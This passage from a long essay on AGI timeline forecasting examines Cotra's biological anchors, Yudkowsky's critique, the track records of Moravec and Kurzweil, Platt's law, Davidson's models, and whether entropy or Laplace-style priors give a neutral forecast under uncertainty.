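The bound removes most of the far tail and leaves the chance of AGI by 2060 at 30%. It is not a good reason to expect AGI around 2050 or to doubt that it will arrive by 2030.

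The assumption of independence makes the bound look stronger than it probably is. If brute force failed, one likely reason would be that general intelligence is harder to produce than anyone thought, which would delay the other routes too. If there were then an 80% chance that the other routes would all take until after 2100, the overall probability of arrival after 2100 would be 16%. Karnofsky's own bound was much weaker. He gave a one-third chance that transformative AI would not arrive this century. The forecaster in the table would reach the same figure if she gave the brute-force route a one in three chance of working, again assuming independence.

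Evidence for a bound can sometimes also change the forecast for near dates. In the table, the forecaster learned about a fallback available late in the century. If she had instead learned that AGI requires less compute than she feared, she should have moved probability from the high requirements to all the lower ones. Reducing the last row to 10% and dividing the other 90% among the remaining rows in proportion to their current probabilities would raise her chance of AGI by 2040 from 15% to 27%. Kokotajlo's ten-year shift comes from this kind of calculation.

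Participants in the dispute over Yudkowsky's essay disagreed about whether evolution's total could have such an effect. One suggested spreading probability evenly over the orders of magnitude between present-day compute and the upper bound. Each would get 5% if there were 20 of them and 2.5% if there were 40, so moving the bound would change the probability of even the nearest ones. Another objected that neural networks might stop improving at any point, regardless of how much computation evolution used. The even spread is reasonable for someone who knows only the two ends. A forecaster who knows how neural networks have improved with scale has better evidence about the nearest orders of magnitude, and should let the bound affect mainly the furthest.

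### Whether there is a lower bound

Critics of the anchors deny that biology sets a minimum on the compute AGI requires, although many people assume that AGI cannot arrive until computers match the brain's computing power. One working method is enough to establish an upper bound, but a forecaster can establish a lower bound only by ruling out every method that needs less compute, including those nobody has thought of. Yudkowsky holds an extreme version of the critics' view, believing that a 1995 home computer would be enough, given the right knowledge. Karnofsky accepts the more modest version, that a breakthrough could make most of the training in Cotra's model unnecessary.

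In *Biological Anchors*, Cotra gives some reasons to read her estimate as a lower bound. The obstacles she expected at early dates limit how soon the route she considered could succeed, but a route that needs less computing power might avoid them.

Karnofsky also relied on something like a lower bound when he rejected probabilities above 50% for 2036. He argued that developers probably wouldn't have enough compute by then for long-horizon training, and he saw no particular reason to expect a completely different approach within 15 years. Even if no new approach appears, his argument depends on Cotra's growth rates, and effective compute has grown much faster than she assumed. Alexander notes that her model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median forecast of 2026. Anyone who used it to rule out early dates would have made a serious mistake.

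Failed attempts are better evidence for a minimum, and Cotra used them to exclude requirements below 10^23 FLOP. Even this minimum becomes less reliable as algorithms improve, because compute that was insufficient with 2020 methods may be enough with later ones.

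## How past compute-matching forecasts have fared

The subtitle of Yudkowsky's essay, "The Trick That Never Works", is a claim about the track record of compute-matching forecasts as well as their reasoning. Such a forecast can be wrong about its biological figure, the date when enough hardware becomes available, or the date of AGI. In the best-known forecasts, most of the hardware dates have passed but most of the AGI dates have not.

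### What Moravec predicted

Moravec began estimating the brain's computing power in the early 1970s, when he found that a mainframe could not process simple stereo images in real time. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004), he recalled that his adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, thought existing computers were fast enough for human-level AI and that only theoretical breakthroughs were missing. Moravec's first estimate was 10^12 operations a second, a million times faster than the machines AI researchers had. In 1974 he thought a project on the scale of the Apollo programme could build such a computer in about ten years. By the end of the decade he was hoping for a project on the scale of a weapons laboratory, which would take about twenty years.

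For his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Hans Moravec worked from the retina because researchers understood it better than the rest of the brain. He estimated that a computer would need a billion operations a second to detect edges and movement as the retina does. He scaled this up by the number of neurons to get 10^13 operations a second for the whole brain. He expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to reach it by 2030.

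In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky has an imagined Moravec conclude that strong AI should arrive "somewhere around 2010". Christiano and Shulman objected in the comments. Christiano took Moravec to expect AI to transform the world somewhere between 2010 and 2030, with wide error bars. The pseudonymous writer gwern said that Moravec thought the research could really start only once hardware was cheap. Yudkowsky answered that gwern was describing Moravec's views of 1998, which Moravec might have revised after ten more years.

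*Mind Children* (Moravec, 1988) supports Yudkowsky's critics. In it, Moravec expected machines to reach human equivalence within forty years, or by 2028. Kirkus Reviews quotes him as believing that robots with human intelligence "will be common within fifty years", or by 2038. He gave 2010 as the date for the supercomputer. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky accepted 2010 to 2020 as Moravec's forecast of AI and still thought it impressive, so he conceded more than he needed to.

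Moravec's later forecasts distinguish more clearly between when hardware would be fast enough and when machines would match people. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998), he scaled up from the retina by volume instead of by neuron count, which raised his estimate for the brain to 10^14. He expected supercomputers to be fast enough within a decade, but argued that nobody would use a twenty-million-dollar machine to imitate one person when millions of people were available. He thought AI would have to wait for cheap computers in the 2020s, and that machines would match the last human skills within about half a century. A year later, *Rise of the Robots* gave 2040 as the date for a robot with human intellectual abilities.

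Moravec's hardware forecasts have done well. He counted several supercomputers above 10^13 operations a second by the early 2000s, including one that Virginia Tech built from 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million. Yudkowsky gives the year as 2008, but either date meets the forecast. The personal computer also looks close to schedule. At the price Cotra estimated for 2020, $1,000 bought about 10^20 FLOP, or 10^12 a second for three years. If prices halve every 2.5 years, the same money will buy 1.6 × 10^13 a second by 2030, slightly above Moravec's 1988 figure and about a sixth of his 1998 one. Consumer graphics cards reached advertised peak speeds of 10^13 a second years before that, though programs rarely run at the peak.

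A nearer-term prediction about abilities did much worse. In 1999 Moravec expected that by 2010 there might be person-sized robots with the mental power of a lizard, about 5 × 10^9 instructions a second, that could do almost any simple chore. Desktop computers of 2010 were faster than that. Robot vacuum cleaners were on sale, but nobody was selling a machine that could also dust the shelves and take out the rubbish. Moravec had written that his assumption would be in doubt if robots still lacked some human or animal skill once computers could match the whole brain. The absence of such a robot in 2010 does not meet that condition, but it shows that a skill can arrive well after the hardware.

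Moravec had already explained one such delay. Between 1960 and 1990, he wrote, computers in general became a hundred thousand times more powerful, but AI researchers' budgets shrank and their programs kept running at about a million instructions a second. He argued that people who judged AI by its slow progress in those decades overlooked the fact that researchers never had the faster machines. This is a reasonable defence of compute as a driver of progress, but it also makes the date when a supercomputer matches the brain less useful, since progress depends on when researchers can use one.

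### Kurzweil's thousand-dollar brain

Ray Kurzweil is an inventor and futurist who spent years promoting graphs of exponential technological progress. In Yudkowsky's paraphrase, Kurzweil forecast in 2001 that matching a human brain would take 2 × 10^16 operations a second and that a $1,000 computer would reach that speed in 2023. Kurzweil has long predicted human-level AI in 2029.

His figure for the brain was 2,000 times higher than Moravec's of 1988, yet he expected a machine of the same price to match the brain's computing power seven years sooner than Moravec did. This was too optimistic. By the same calculation as before, $1,000 in 2023 bought a little over 2 × 10^12 operations a second, several thousand times too few. Even the advertised peak speed of a graphics card at that price fell well short.

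At a talk around 2004, Yudkowsky questioned a different part of the forecast. Kurzweil expected computing to keep improving at its usual rate for decades after machines matched human intelligence. Yudkowsky asked why faster-thinking machines would not speed up the research and break the trend. Kurzweil replied that the machines' research was what would keep the trend going. Compute-based forecasts did not include this kind of feedback until much later.

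| Forecast | Biological figure | Date for the hardware | Date for the AI | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | 10^13 operations a second | Supercomputer before 2010, $1,000 computer by 2030 | 2028 to 2038 | Supercomputer arrived in time, cheap computer close to schedule, AI date still ahead |
| Moravec, 1998 and 1999 | 10^14 operations a second | Cheap computers in the 2020s | 2040 to about 2048 | Cheap computer possibly a few years late, AI date still ahead |
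| Kurzweil, 2001 | 2 × 10^16 operations a second | $1,000 computer in 2023 | 2029 | Hardware date missed, AI date still ahead |
| Cotra, 2020 | 10^15 FLOP a second, converted into training runs of 10^28 to 10^41 FLOP | Median of 2052 | About 2050 | Effective compute growing much faster than she expected, AI date still ahead |

None of these forecast dates for AI has passed, so it is too early to say that the method never works. The simpler idea that AGI appears as soon as some computer matches the brain has failed, but neither Moravec nor Cotra held it.

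### Platt's law

Yudkowsky was also suspicious because Cotra's median, 32 years away, fit Platt's law, the writer Charles Platt's observation that forecasters always put strong AI thirty years away. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction author, cited Platt's observation in a 1993 speech, and he predicted in its abstract that superhuman intelligence would arrive within thirty years. If forecasters say thirty years because it sounds reasonable in any decade, they would say it whatever the true date was, and the forecast would have a likelihood ratio of 1.

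Matthew Barnett tested Platt's law by drawing it as a line on a graph of past forecasts from AI Impacts, and thought it held up well for a half-joking law. Another commenter found that the data were reasonably good only from 1994 on, and that the median forecast since then was about 35 years away. Karnofsky disagreed with Barnett. He thought a trend line through the same data would lie some way from Platt's and would have predicted a longer wait than Cotra's forecast. His own median was 40 years away, and he knew several people who had drawn medians of 15 years or less from her report.

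Individual forecasts can vary widely around a median of 35 years, so the median is little evidence of whether a given forecaster was drawn to thirty. Following one person over time is more revealing, because someone who always says thirty years will move the date back by about a year every year. Moravec's date for human-level machines moved like this, from 2028 in the 1988 book to 2040 eleven years later, although his predicted wait was about forty years. His date for cheap hardware stayed near 2030 because a faster fall in prices offset a tenfold increase in his estimate for the brain. By 2022, Cotra had instead moved her own date earlier, to 2040, cutting the predicted wait from 32 years to 18.

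Kokotajlo thought the law was important to Yudkowsky's case, because there would be less reason to suspect bias in Cotra's choice of inputs if most forecasters had said ten years or sixty. Shimi thought Yudkowsky could have left it out without weakening any of his arguments. That is true of the argument from the differences between brains and computers, which does not depend on what other forecasters said. But Kokotajlo is right about the published median, because its inputs left room for bias.

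Karnofsky also argued, independently of the graph, that "a few decades" had been a good answer for the last few decades if transformative AI arrives around 2060, as he expected, and even more so if it arrives sooner, as Yudkowsky expected. If AGI arrives in 2035, a forecast of thirty years was exactly right in 2005 and off by at most ten years from 1995 to 2015. This answers the charge that such forecasts have a bad record. But someone who gave the same answer out of habit would have done just as well in those years, and would have been 45 years too early in 1960. Karnofsky acknowledged that his point was not an argument that Cotra's estimate was correct.

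### Compared with what?

Christiano thought that anyone who says a forecasting method has failed should compare it with the other methods available at the time. His impression was that forecasts resembling biological anchors had done relatively well, though he said evidence could easily change his mind. Oliver Habryka, another commenter, objected that good forecasters often cannot explain everything they do, so a criticism can be useful without a complete alternative. Christiano agreed that Yudkowsky did not need to describe a better method precisely. But he thought "never works" was an overstatement without evidence about past results, and that such evidence is hard to give without naming a comparison.

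Moravec had several kinds of rivals. McCarthy waited for breakthroughs, an approach that gave no date. Roboticists in the 1950s had expected household robots within a decade or two. By 1998, according to Moravec, many experienced AI researchers scoffed at a forecast of a few decades and suggested a few centuries, because the field had achieved so little. The table compares some of the forecast dates under two assumptions about when AGI arrives. It treats "within forty years" as the fortieth year and "a few centuries" as 200 years.

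| Forecast | Date | Error if AGI arrives in 2030 | Error if AGI arrives in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | 2028 | 2 years early | 22 years early |
| Vinge, 1993 | 2023 | 7 years early | 27 years early |
| Sceptical AI researchers, 1998 | 2198 | 168 years late | 148 years late |
| Moravec, 1999 | 2040 | 10 years late | 10 years early |
| Yudkowsky, 1999 | 2020 | 10 years early | 30 years early |
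| Cotra, 2020 | 2052 | 22 years late | 2 years late |

Moravec does at least as well as his contemporaries in both columns, and far better than the researchers who extrapolated from AI's past achievements. This supports Christiano's impression, although the sample is very small and all the forecasts are about the same event.

The table also shows why an accurate date is not enough to show that a method was sound. If AGI arrives in 2030, Moravec's 1988 forecast will have been twenty years closer than Cotra's from 2020, even though he did not count the compute needed for training. By 1998 he had described a separate training phase, in which supercomputers at the factory, perhaps a thousand times more powerful than a robot's own, would learn from large amounts of data and copy the results into every robot. But he did not add this to his estimate of the hardware that AI required, so he would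 have been close to the right year partly by luck.

### Why Cotra's date now looks too late

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, published a successor to Cotra's model in 2023. It added the feedback loop that Yudkowsky had raised with Kurzweil, in which AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, this moved the median forecast from 2053 to 2043. Alexander points out that the feedback loop cannot explain why progress has outpaced Cotra's forecast so far, because AI had barely begun to speed up its own development.

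The explanation he prefers comes from John Crox's 2025 review of Davidson's model, which compared the model's inputs with Epoch AI's measurements for 2020 to 2025. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow by a factor of about 3.6 a year. It grew by a factor of about 10.7 a year, because physical compute grew 3.6-fold and algorithms became 3 times more efficient each year. The expected growth in effective compute and the measured growth in physical compute are both 3.6 by coincidence.

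Most of the shortfall was in algorithmic progress, which the forecasters had estimated at about 30% a year and Epoch AI at 200%. Dividing the expected total growth of 3.6 times a year by 1.3 for algorithms implies that the forecasters expected physical compute to grow about 2.8 times a year. They were close on spending and the price of compute, but Alexander notes that they left out the increasing length of training runs. The next table separates the two errors, using the waiting-time formula and the same gap of twelve orders of magnitude above GPT-3.

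| Growth rates used | Yearly growth in effective compute | Years to close the gap | Date, counting from 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both as the forecasters expected | 3.6 times | 21.6 | 2042 |
| Physical compute as measured, algorithms as expected | 4.7 times | 17.9 | 2038 |
| Algorithms as measured, physical compute as expected | 8.3 times | 13.1 | 2033 |
| Both as measured | 10.7 times | 11.7 | 2032 |

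Correcting only the algorithmic rate moves the date by more than eight of the ten years. When Crox put the measured rates into Davidson's model, it gave a date of about 2030 for AGI. Alexander remarks that this matches current opinion, but the agreement is weak confirmation because many forecasters in 2026 have shortened their timelines after watching the same rapid growth that Crox put into the model. The corrected date is also uncertain because other estimates of how fast algorithms improve differ widely from Epoch AI's.

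Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, had identified the weakness about two years after Cotra's report. He expected algorithms to improve faster than she did. He also thought her model was overconfident because it used single values for quantities such as algorithmic efficiency instead of probability distributions that change over time. In the table's simple calculation, algorithmic gains of 1.3 and 3 times a year produce dates nine years apart. Had Cotra given the two rates equal weight, her forecast would have given more probability to early dates.

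Alexander is encouraged that Cotra's report would still have looked prescient six years later if two of its inputs, or even one, had been corrected. But he also concludes that one bad input was enough to spoil the headline date. He is unsure whether her anchors gave a sensible result because averaging several guesses works or because she was lucky. He thinks her own forecast is probably now even earlier than the 2040 date she gave in 2022.

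### The anchors themselves are still untested

None of this shows whether Cotra's biological figures were right. If effective compute grows faster than expected, AGI should arrive sooner, but that doesn't test her estimates of how much compute AGI requires. Those estimates can be checked only when AGI arrives, by finding out how much effective compute its developers used. As of October 2026, there is no general agreement that AGI has arrived.

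Faster growth brings the test closer. The table below shows when effective compute would reach the median of each of Cotra's anchors, starting from GPT-3's 10^23 FLOP in 2020.

| Anchor | Median requirement (FLOP) | Date at 3.6 times a year | Date at 10.7 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 2029 | 2025 |
| Short horizon | 10^31 | 2034 | 2028 |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 2039 | 2030 |
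| Medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 2041 | 2031 |
| Long horizon | 10^38 | 2047 | 2035 |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 2052 | 2037 |

At the measured rate, developers passed the lifetime median around 2025. That counts only slightly against the lifetime anchor, because half of its distribution lies above the median and Cotra gave it a weight of just 5%. If growth continues at the same rate for another five years, developers will also pass the short-horizon, genome and medium-horizon medians. AGI arriving in that period would fit the middle of her range; otherwise, it would be more likely that the higher anchors are right, or that the sceptics are right to doubt the whole method. A slowdown in spending or algorithmic progress would postpone this test.

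Alexander thinks the anchor based on a horizon of seconds is already ruled out, because AI systems had moved beyond tasks that take people seconds and AGI had not appeared. He cites measurements by METR, an organisation that tracks how long people need for the tasks that AI systems can complete. He also doubts that AGI will need a horizon of years, because most human projects are shorter or can be divided into shorter ones.

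His first conclusion is premature, because METR's horizon is the length of a task that a finished system can do, while Cotra's is the length of a training example. A model might train on examples that each last a few seconds and still become able to do a day's work. It would be better evidence against the short-horizon anchor if effective compute passed 10^31 FLOP by a wide margin without producing AGI, but by the calculation above, it has not yet reached that figure.

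### Yudkowsky's own forecasts

In 1999, aged nineteen, Yudkowsky wrote that the "most realistic estimate" for an AI that improves itself beyond human level was 2020, and that a nanotechnology war would come before 2015. Neither happened. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* he lists his teenage self among the people who tried biology-inspired forecasting and failed. By that account, his own forecast is the method's clearest failure so far. He dislikes the suggestion that his mistake shows nobody else could do better, and says the right answer in 1999 was "I don't know".

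Christiano thought Moravec's 1988 views looked more reasonable in hindsight than the views Yudkowsky held ten years later. Yudkowsky also concedes a mistake in the other direction. He had argued with the economist Robin Hanson about how far AI methods would generalise without being specially adjusted for each field. He meant his claims as lower bounds on performance, but judging by how he felt when AlphaGo and GPT-3 appeared, he thinks he had partly forgotten this.

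His position in 2021 is harder to score. He declined to name a median year, because he thought naming years was harmful and feared his stated probabilities would be worse than his intuitions. He said only that his behaviour seemed to reveal a median well before 2050. If AGI arrives around 2030, that will have been a better guide than Cotra's median of 2052. But critics can work out how wrong Cotra was, because she gave probabilities for particular years, including 10% by 2031, whereas "well before 2050" is too vague to score that way.

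Yudkowsky also made a more specific, mocking prediction that two years before the end of the world, somebody would publish another biologically inspired estimate putting AGI thirty years away. Crox's recalculation of the best-known model of this kind gave a date only about five years away. If AGI comes at about that time, the model's forecast will have moved much closer to the right date beforehand, and Yudkowsky's prediction will have been wrong.

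In late 2025 he invited people to contradict his account of what Open Philanthropy had believed about AI. One defender answered that biological anchors were the worst way to predict AGI except for all the others, which is close to Christiano's standard. A critic asked whether it was a mistake to invest heavily in an argument that seemed crazy in absolute terms, even if no better one existed. The defender agreed that it would usually be a mistake to adopt the resulting probabilities directly, to stop looking for other arguments, or to do something that would be seriously harmful if the forecast was somewhat wrong.

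The defender also thought the foundation's decision to prepare for AGI looked great in hindsight. Between about 2016 and 2020, when most people thought AGI was a long way off, its staff concluded that there was a real chance of AGI within two decades and put considerable effort into preparing for it. This is a fair reply to the charge that the foundation ignored early dates, but it is weak support for the anchors, because the defender said the staff had other reasons for their view and Cotra did not release her report until September 2020.

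## What wide uncertainty looks like and which way doubt should move a forecast

A forecaster who rejects the biological anchors still has to believe something about when AGI will arrive. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, the imagined Open Philanthropy says that a Bayesian "needs a probability distribution from somewhere". Yudkowsky agrees that anyone who makes plans implicitly treats some dates as more probable than others. But he thinks a wise forecaster will admit that these probabilities are intuitive and will not expect them to be very good.

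If there were a neutral distribution that expressed pure ignorance, a forecaster who doubted her own reasoning could move her forecast towards it, and everybody would agree on the direction. Several people in the dispute have looked for such a distribution or assumed they had one.

### Entropy and the argument from humility

Entropy measures how widely a distribution spreads its probability. To calculate it in bits, a forecaster multiplies each year's probability by the base-2 logarithm of that probability, adds up the results and reverses the sign. A forecast with all its probability on a single year has an entropy of zero. One with its probability spread evenly over 32 years has an entropy of 5 bits, and each doubling of the number of years adds one more bit.

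Yudkowsky's dialogue includes a character called Humbali, who sees himself as a champion of intellectual humility. Humbali notices that Yudkowsky expects AGI sooner than Open Philanthropy does, and reasons that Yudkowsky must be putting more probability on each year before 2050, which gives his forecast lower entropy. Humbali concludes that, to the extent Yudkowsky might be wrong, he should move towards maximum entropy and so towards later dates. Yudkowsky asks readers to judge this argument for themselves before he gives his answer.

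He answers that the same argument would also justify overconfident forecasts. Suppose someone reasons that humans have existed for at least 50,000 years without building AGI, and will probably take about another 50,000. An even spread over the next 100,000 years has a median of 50,000 years and an entropy of 16.6 bits, compared with 6.6 for an even spread over the next century. By Humbali's standard this forecast is extremely humble. Yet it gives AGI only a 1% chance of arriving in the next thousand years, and Humbali admits he would call anyone who said so overconfident.

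Humbali then changes his position and decides that a median of about 30 years, with the probability spread over the next century, is as uncertain as anyone can realistically be. He argues that a wider spread would mean claiming that AGI probably won't arrive within 30 years, and a narrower one would mean claiming that it probably will. This argument no longer has anything to do with entropy. Any median divides the probability in half, so someone whose median was 10 years or 200 could use the same argument to defend it.

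Yudkowsky also asks why doubt should move him towards Humbali's forecast when it could equally move him towards the average person's opinion. Earlier in the dialogue, Humbali wanted uncertain people to centre their forecasts first on Moravec's 2010 and then on the computation performed by evolution. Each time, he treated the latest published estimate as the humble default. Yudkowsky wrote the exchange after meeting someone who was offended that he had not moved towards Open Philanthropy's forecast, but he added that Open Philanthropy itself did not argue this way.

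Several readers answered the exercise in the comments on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. Adele Lopez wrote that a probability distribution should already reflect the forecaster's uncertainty, so the forecaster should not move the median until she observes something new. Rafael Harth agreed, and added that if she learns a step in her model is wrong, she should move back towards what she believed before she adopted the model, which need not have higher entropy. He gave an even spread over the next 10,000 years as an example of a high-entropy forecast that is absurdly confident, since it leaves a 1% chance of AGI this century.

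The commenter So8res thought the right correction depended on the kind of mistake. A forecaster who miscalculated should move back towards her prior, which in his view should favour simple hypotheses rather than the widest spread. One who had failed to think of the right hypothesis could still ask what the ones she had missed were likely to have in common.

Another reader observed that raising a forecast's entropy can even make the predicted date earlier, because a forecaster can move probability from the peak around 2050 to years close to the present. The table shows an invented example for a forecaster in 2020.

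| AGI arrives | Original forecast | Flatter forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 to 2030 | 5% | 20% |
| 2031 to 2040 | 15% | 20% |
| 2041 to 2050 | 30% | 20% |
| 2051 to 2060 | 30% | 20% |
| 2061 to 2070 | 15% | 15% |
| 2071 to 2080 | 5% | 5% |
| Median | 2050 | 2045 |
| Entropy, counting decades | 2.30 bits | 2.48 bits |

### Why there is no neutral distribution

David A. Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher who posts as davidad, found a deeper problem with Humbali's argument. Entropy is defined only relative to a base measure, which sets which outcomes count as equally large. Without other constraints, the distribution with the highest entropy is the base measure, so maximizing entropy just gives back what the forecaster assumed at the start.

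Sometimes there is a good reason to choose a particular base measure. Relabelling the cards in a shuffled deck doesn't change the problem, so it makes sense to treat every order as equally probable. This reasoning doesn't work for years, because reversing their order would change the problem. There is also no last year in which AGI could arrive, so a forecaster can always raise the entropy by spreading the probability over a longer period. As Dalrymple notes, this means no distribution over unlimited time has the maximum entropy.

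Even after setting a limit on how long AGI could take, a forecaster could plausibly express ignorance in ways that produce very different forecasts. Suppose she is sure that AGI will take between 1 and 1,000 years and claims to know nothing else. If she spreads her probability evenly over the years, her median is about 500 years away and the chance of AGI within ten years is about 1%. If she spreads it evenly on a logarithmic scale, giving equal probability to 1 to 10 years, 10 to 100 and 100 to 1,000, her median is about 32 years away and the chance within ten years is about 33%.

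Dalrymple nevertheless wrote, in a comment on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, that the anchors partly informed his own forecast, and that someone with no idea how AGI comes about would do well to start from Open Philanthropy's distribution. This is sensible for people who have no model of their own, but it gives someone who does have one no reason to move towards Open Philanthropy's distribution merely because she might be wrong.

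### Counting years or counting compute

The same difficulty affects the best-known rule for estimating the chance of something that has never happened. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who applied it to whether the sun will rise tomorrow, imagined repeated trials that each have the same unknown chance of success. He treated every value of that chance as equally likely beforehand. After *n* trials without a success, his rule gives

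chance of no success in the next *m* trials = (*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + *m* + 1)

AI became a research field in 1956, so a forecaster in 2026 might count 70 years without AGI. The chance of AGI in the next five years is then 1 − 71/76, or about 7%. Dividing the time more finely makes almost no difference. Using 840 past months and 60 future ones gives 1 − 841/901, which is also about 7%.

The result depends heavily on the starting date. Yudkowsky's 50,000-year forecast follows much the same logic, counting from when humans first appeared. By Laplace's rule, the chance of AGI in the next five years would then be about 0.01%. Most people would reject this figure because nobody was trying to build AGI for nearly all of that time, but rejecting it requires using some knowledge of what makes AGI more likely.

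A forecaster who thinks progress depends on compute could count orders of magnitude instead of years. Suppose the compute available for AI has grown by 20 orders of magnitude without producing AGI and will grow by another 5 in the next five years. The chance of AGI in those five years is then 1 − 21/26, or about 19%. These counts are illustrative, but 5 orders of magnitude in five years is close to the growth rate for effective compute that *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* takes from Epoch AI. The estimate is 19% rather than the 7% from counting years because the next five years would add a quarter to the growth in compute so far, but only a fourteenth to the number of years.

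If growth in compute slowed to one order of magnitude in five years, the estimate would fall to 4.5%, and if growth stopped, it would fall to zero. An estimate based on calendar time would stay at 7% regardless of compute growth. Someone who measures time by growth in compute has therefore already accepted that hardware matters to the date, before looking at any biological figure. She may still reject the biological anchors, since this calculation doesn't depend on the brain. But she cannot call the calculation a neutral starting point while also claiming that growth in compute is no evidence of when AGI will arrive.

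### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Tom Davidson tried to make such choices systematically in his 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*. He asked what someone should believe about when AGI will arrive if they knew when AI research began and how often comparable projects succeed, but nothing about how close AI systems had come to AGI. He meant the answer to be a starting point to adjust with other evidence.

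Laplace's rule is a flawed starting point because it implies that AGI had a 50% chance of arriving in the first year, or in the first month if the forecaster counts months. Davidson replaced the 50% with a much smaller first-trial probability, which he estimated from other cases, such as how often ambitious research fields achieve their goals and how long mathematicians take to settle famous conjectures. He chose about 1 in 300 per year and considered anything from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 reasonable.

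The new formula is a small change to Laplace's. If the first-trial probability is *p* and *k* is 1/*p* − 1, then

chance of no success in the next *m* trials = (*n* + *k*) ÷ (*n* + *m* + *k*)

With a first-trial probability of one half, *k* is 1 and this is Laplace's rule. With a probability of 1 in 300, *k* is 299, which has the same effect as adding 298 years of failure to the record. The 64 years from 1956 to 2020 passed without AGI, so the chance of AGI in the following 16 years was 1 − 363/379, or about 4%. Davidson's whole range of first-trial probabilities gives between 1.5% and 9%.

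He repeated the calculation, measuring time by the growth in researchers' work and in compute. These versions tended to give higher probabilities because both inputs were growing quickly. His overall central estimate was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a range of 1% to 18%, and about a 20% chance by 2100.

Critics of this kind of prior mainly object that forecasters still have to use judgment to set its inputs. They must decide which past projects resemble AGI, when the attempt began and what counts as a trial, and there is no neutral way to make any of these choices. A forecaster who compares AGI with curing a common disease will get a different first-trial probability from one who compares it with proving a theorem. The formula also treats all trials as equally promising at the outset, even though everyone would agree that AGI was less likely in 1957 than in 2025.

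The criticism is correct and means the result shouldn't be presented as objective, but it is no reason to skip the calculation. A forecaster who uses Davidson's method has to state her choices, so others can change one and see the effect. The method also shows that the probability of AGI soon is not negligible even when the forecast ignores biology completely. In 2026 the larger weakness is the information the method deliberately leaves out, because five years of rapid progress are much stronger evidence about the near future than the number of years since 1956.

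### Keeping more than one distribution

If none of these choices is clearly right, a forecaster could decline to choose. Some statisticians and philosophers hold that when the evidence does not justify a single distribution, a forecaster should keep the whole set of distributions it allows, which would give a range of probabilities. The table shows one such set for the next five years, using the calculations above.

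| How the forecaster counts | Chance of AGI in the next five years |
|---|---|
| Years since 1956, with a first-year chance of 1 in 300 | 1.3% |
| Orders of magnitude of compute, 20 so far and 1 to come | 4.5% |
| Years since 1956, by Laplace's rule | 7% |
| Orders of magnitude of compute, 20 so far and 5 to come | 19% |

Some forecasts already give a wide range of dates. In 1993 Vernor Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Yudkowsky thinks this was a more serious statement than Vinge's headline figure of thirty years. The range is compatible with many probability distributions, including some that put most of the probability near 2010 and others near 2029.

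A set of distributions describes ignorance more accurately than a single one, but it may not settle what to do. Suppose an emergency plan costs $10 million and would prevent $100 million of losses if AGI arrived within five years. Paying for it makes sense if the chance of that arrival is above 10%. Only the last of the four rows in the table supports paying.

The forecaster could act on the most alarming distribution, but whoever proposes the most extreme one that she can't rule out will control her budget. If she acts only when all her distributions agree, she will do nothing, just as if she were sure that the chance was below 10%. Averaging the four rows gives 8%, so she would again spend nothing. But the average is itself a single distribution, and she has not justified weighting the four rows equally. As Yudkowsky's remark about planning implies, a person who refuses to state a probability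 will still make the choices of someone who had one.

A planner who can't settle on one probability distribution can sometimes choose a plan that works under every distribution in the set. Yudkowsky recommends something like this in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* when he tells people with no special knowledge to adopt a general policy that doesn't depend on more than two years' warning. One commenter, RomanS, compared the situation to a yearly game of Russian roulette in which nobody knows how many bullets are in the gun. RomanS argued that a player should try to escape the game rather than calculate the year of his death, but added that the calculation was not entirely useless, because the escape plan might depend on how long he had.

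That exception covers many real decisions. Kokotajlo wanted a distribution so he could choose research projects and advise people on whether to go to graduate school. A student who spends five years on a doctorate will have made a good choice if AGI is 30 years away and perhaps a poor one if it is three. No choice suits both cases, so she has to estimate how probable each is.

### Lowering a probability for the burden of proof

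Forecasters often deal with doubt by adjusting their final number. Karnofsky would have been mildly surprised if his forecast for 2060 had not come true, which matched a probability of 60% to 65%, but he cut the figure to about 50%. He considered the burden of proof "significant though not overwhelming".

This is a larger adjustment than it looks. If he started at 62.5%, his odds fall from 5:3 to even. Evidence 1.7 times as probable if transformative AI arrives after 2060 as if it arrives before would have led him to make the same change. If the chance of arrival were the same every year from 2021, his median would move from about 2049 to 2060. That eleven-year delay is twice the effect of a thousandfold error in the anchor at the growth rate Cotra expected.

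A burden of proof is a rule about who has to persuade whom. In a criminal trial, jurors acquit a defendant they think is probably guilty because a wrongful conviction is especially bad. They can still think he probably did it. Similarly, a forecaster could keep her probability at 62.5% but require a higher probability before taking an expensive or irreversible step. If she lowers her probability instead, she will also prepare less in cases where being unprepared is the greater danger.

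Karnofsky's decision to lower his estimate makes more sense as a response to the record of claims that the world is about to change completely, which have usually been wrong. His sense of mild surprise came mostly from thinking about how much compute there would be in 2060. If that sense did not already reflect the record, the record justified lowering his estimate, but if it did, he counted the same evidence twice. His explanation does not show which happened, so the size of the adjustment is hard to defend, even though its direction is reasonable.

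### Uncertainty is not safety

A much worse mistake is to treat a forecast's unreliability as a reason to expect nothing soon. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander calls this the "Safe Uncertainty Fallacy". Many critics noticed that Cotra's model was imperfect and concluded that they could keep believing everything would be normal. But if a forecast could be wrong, AGI could also come sooner than it implies. Alexander thinks people who understand this will want any information they can get, including forecasts they know are full of errors.

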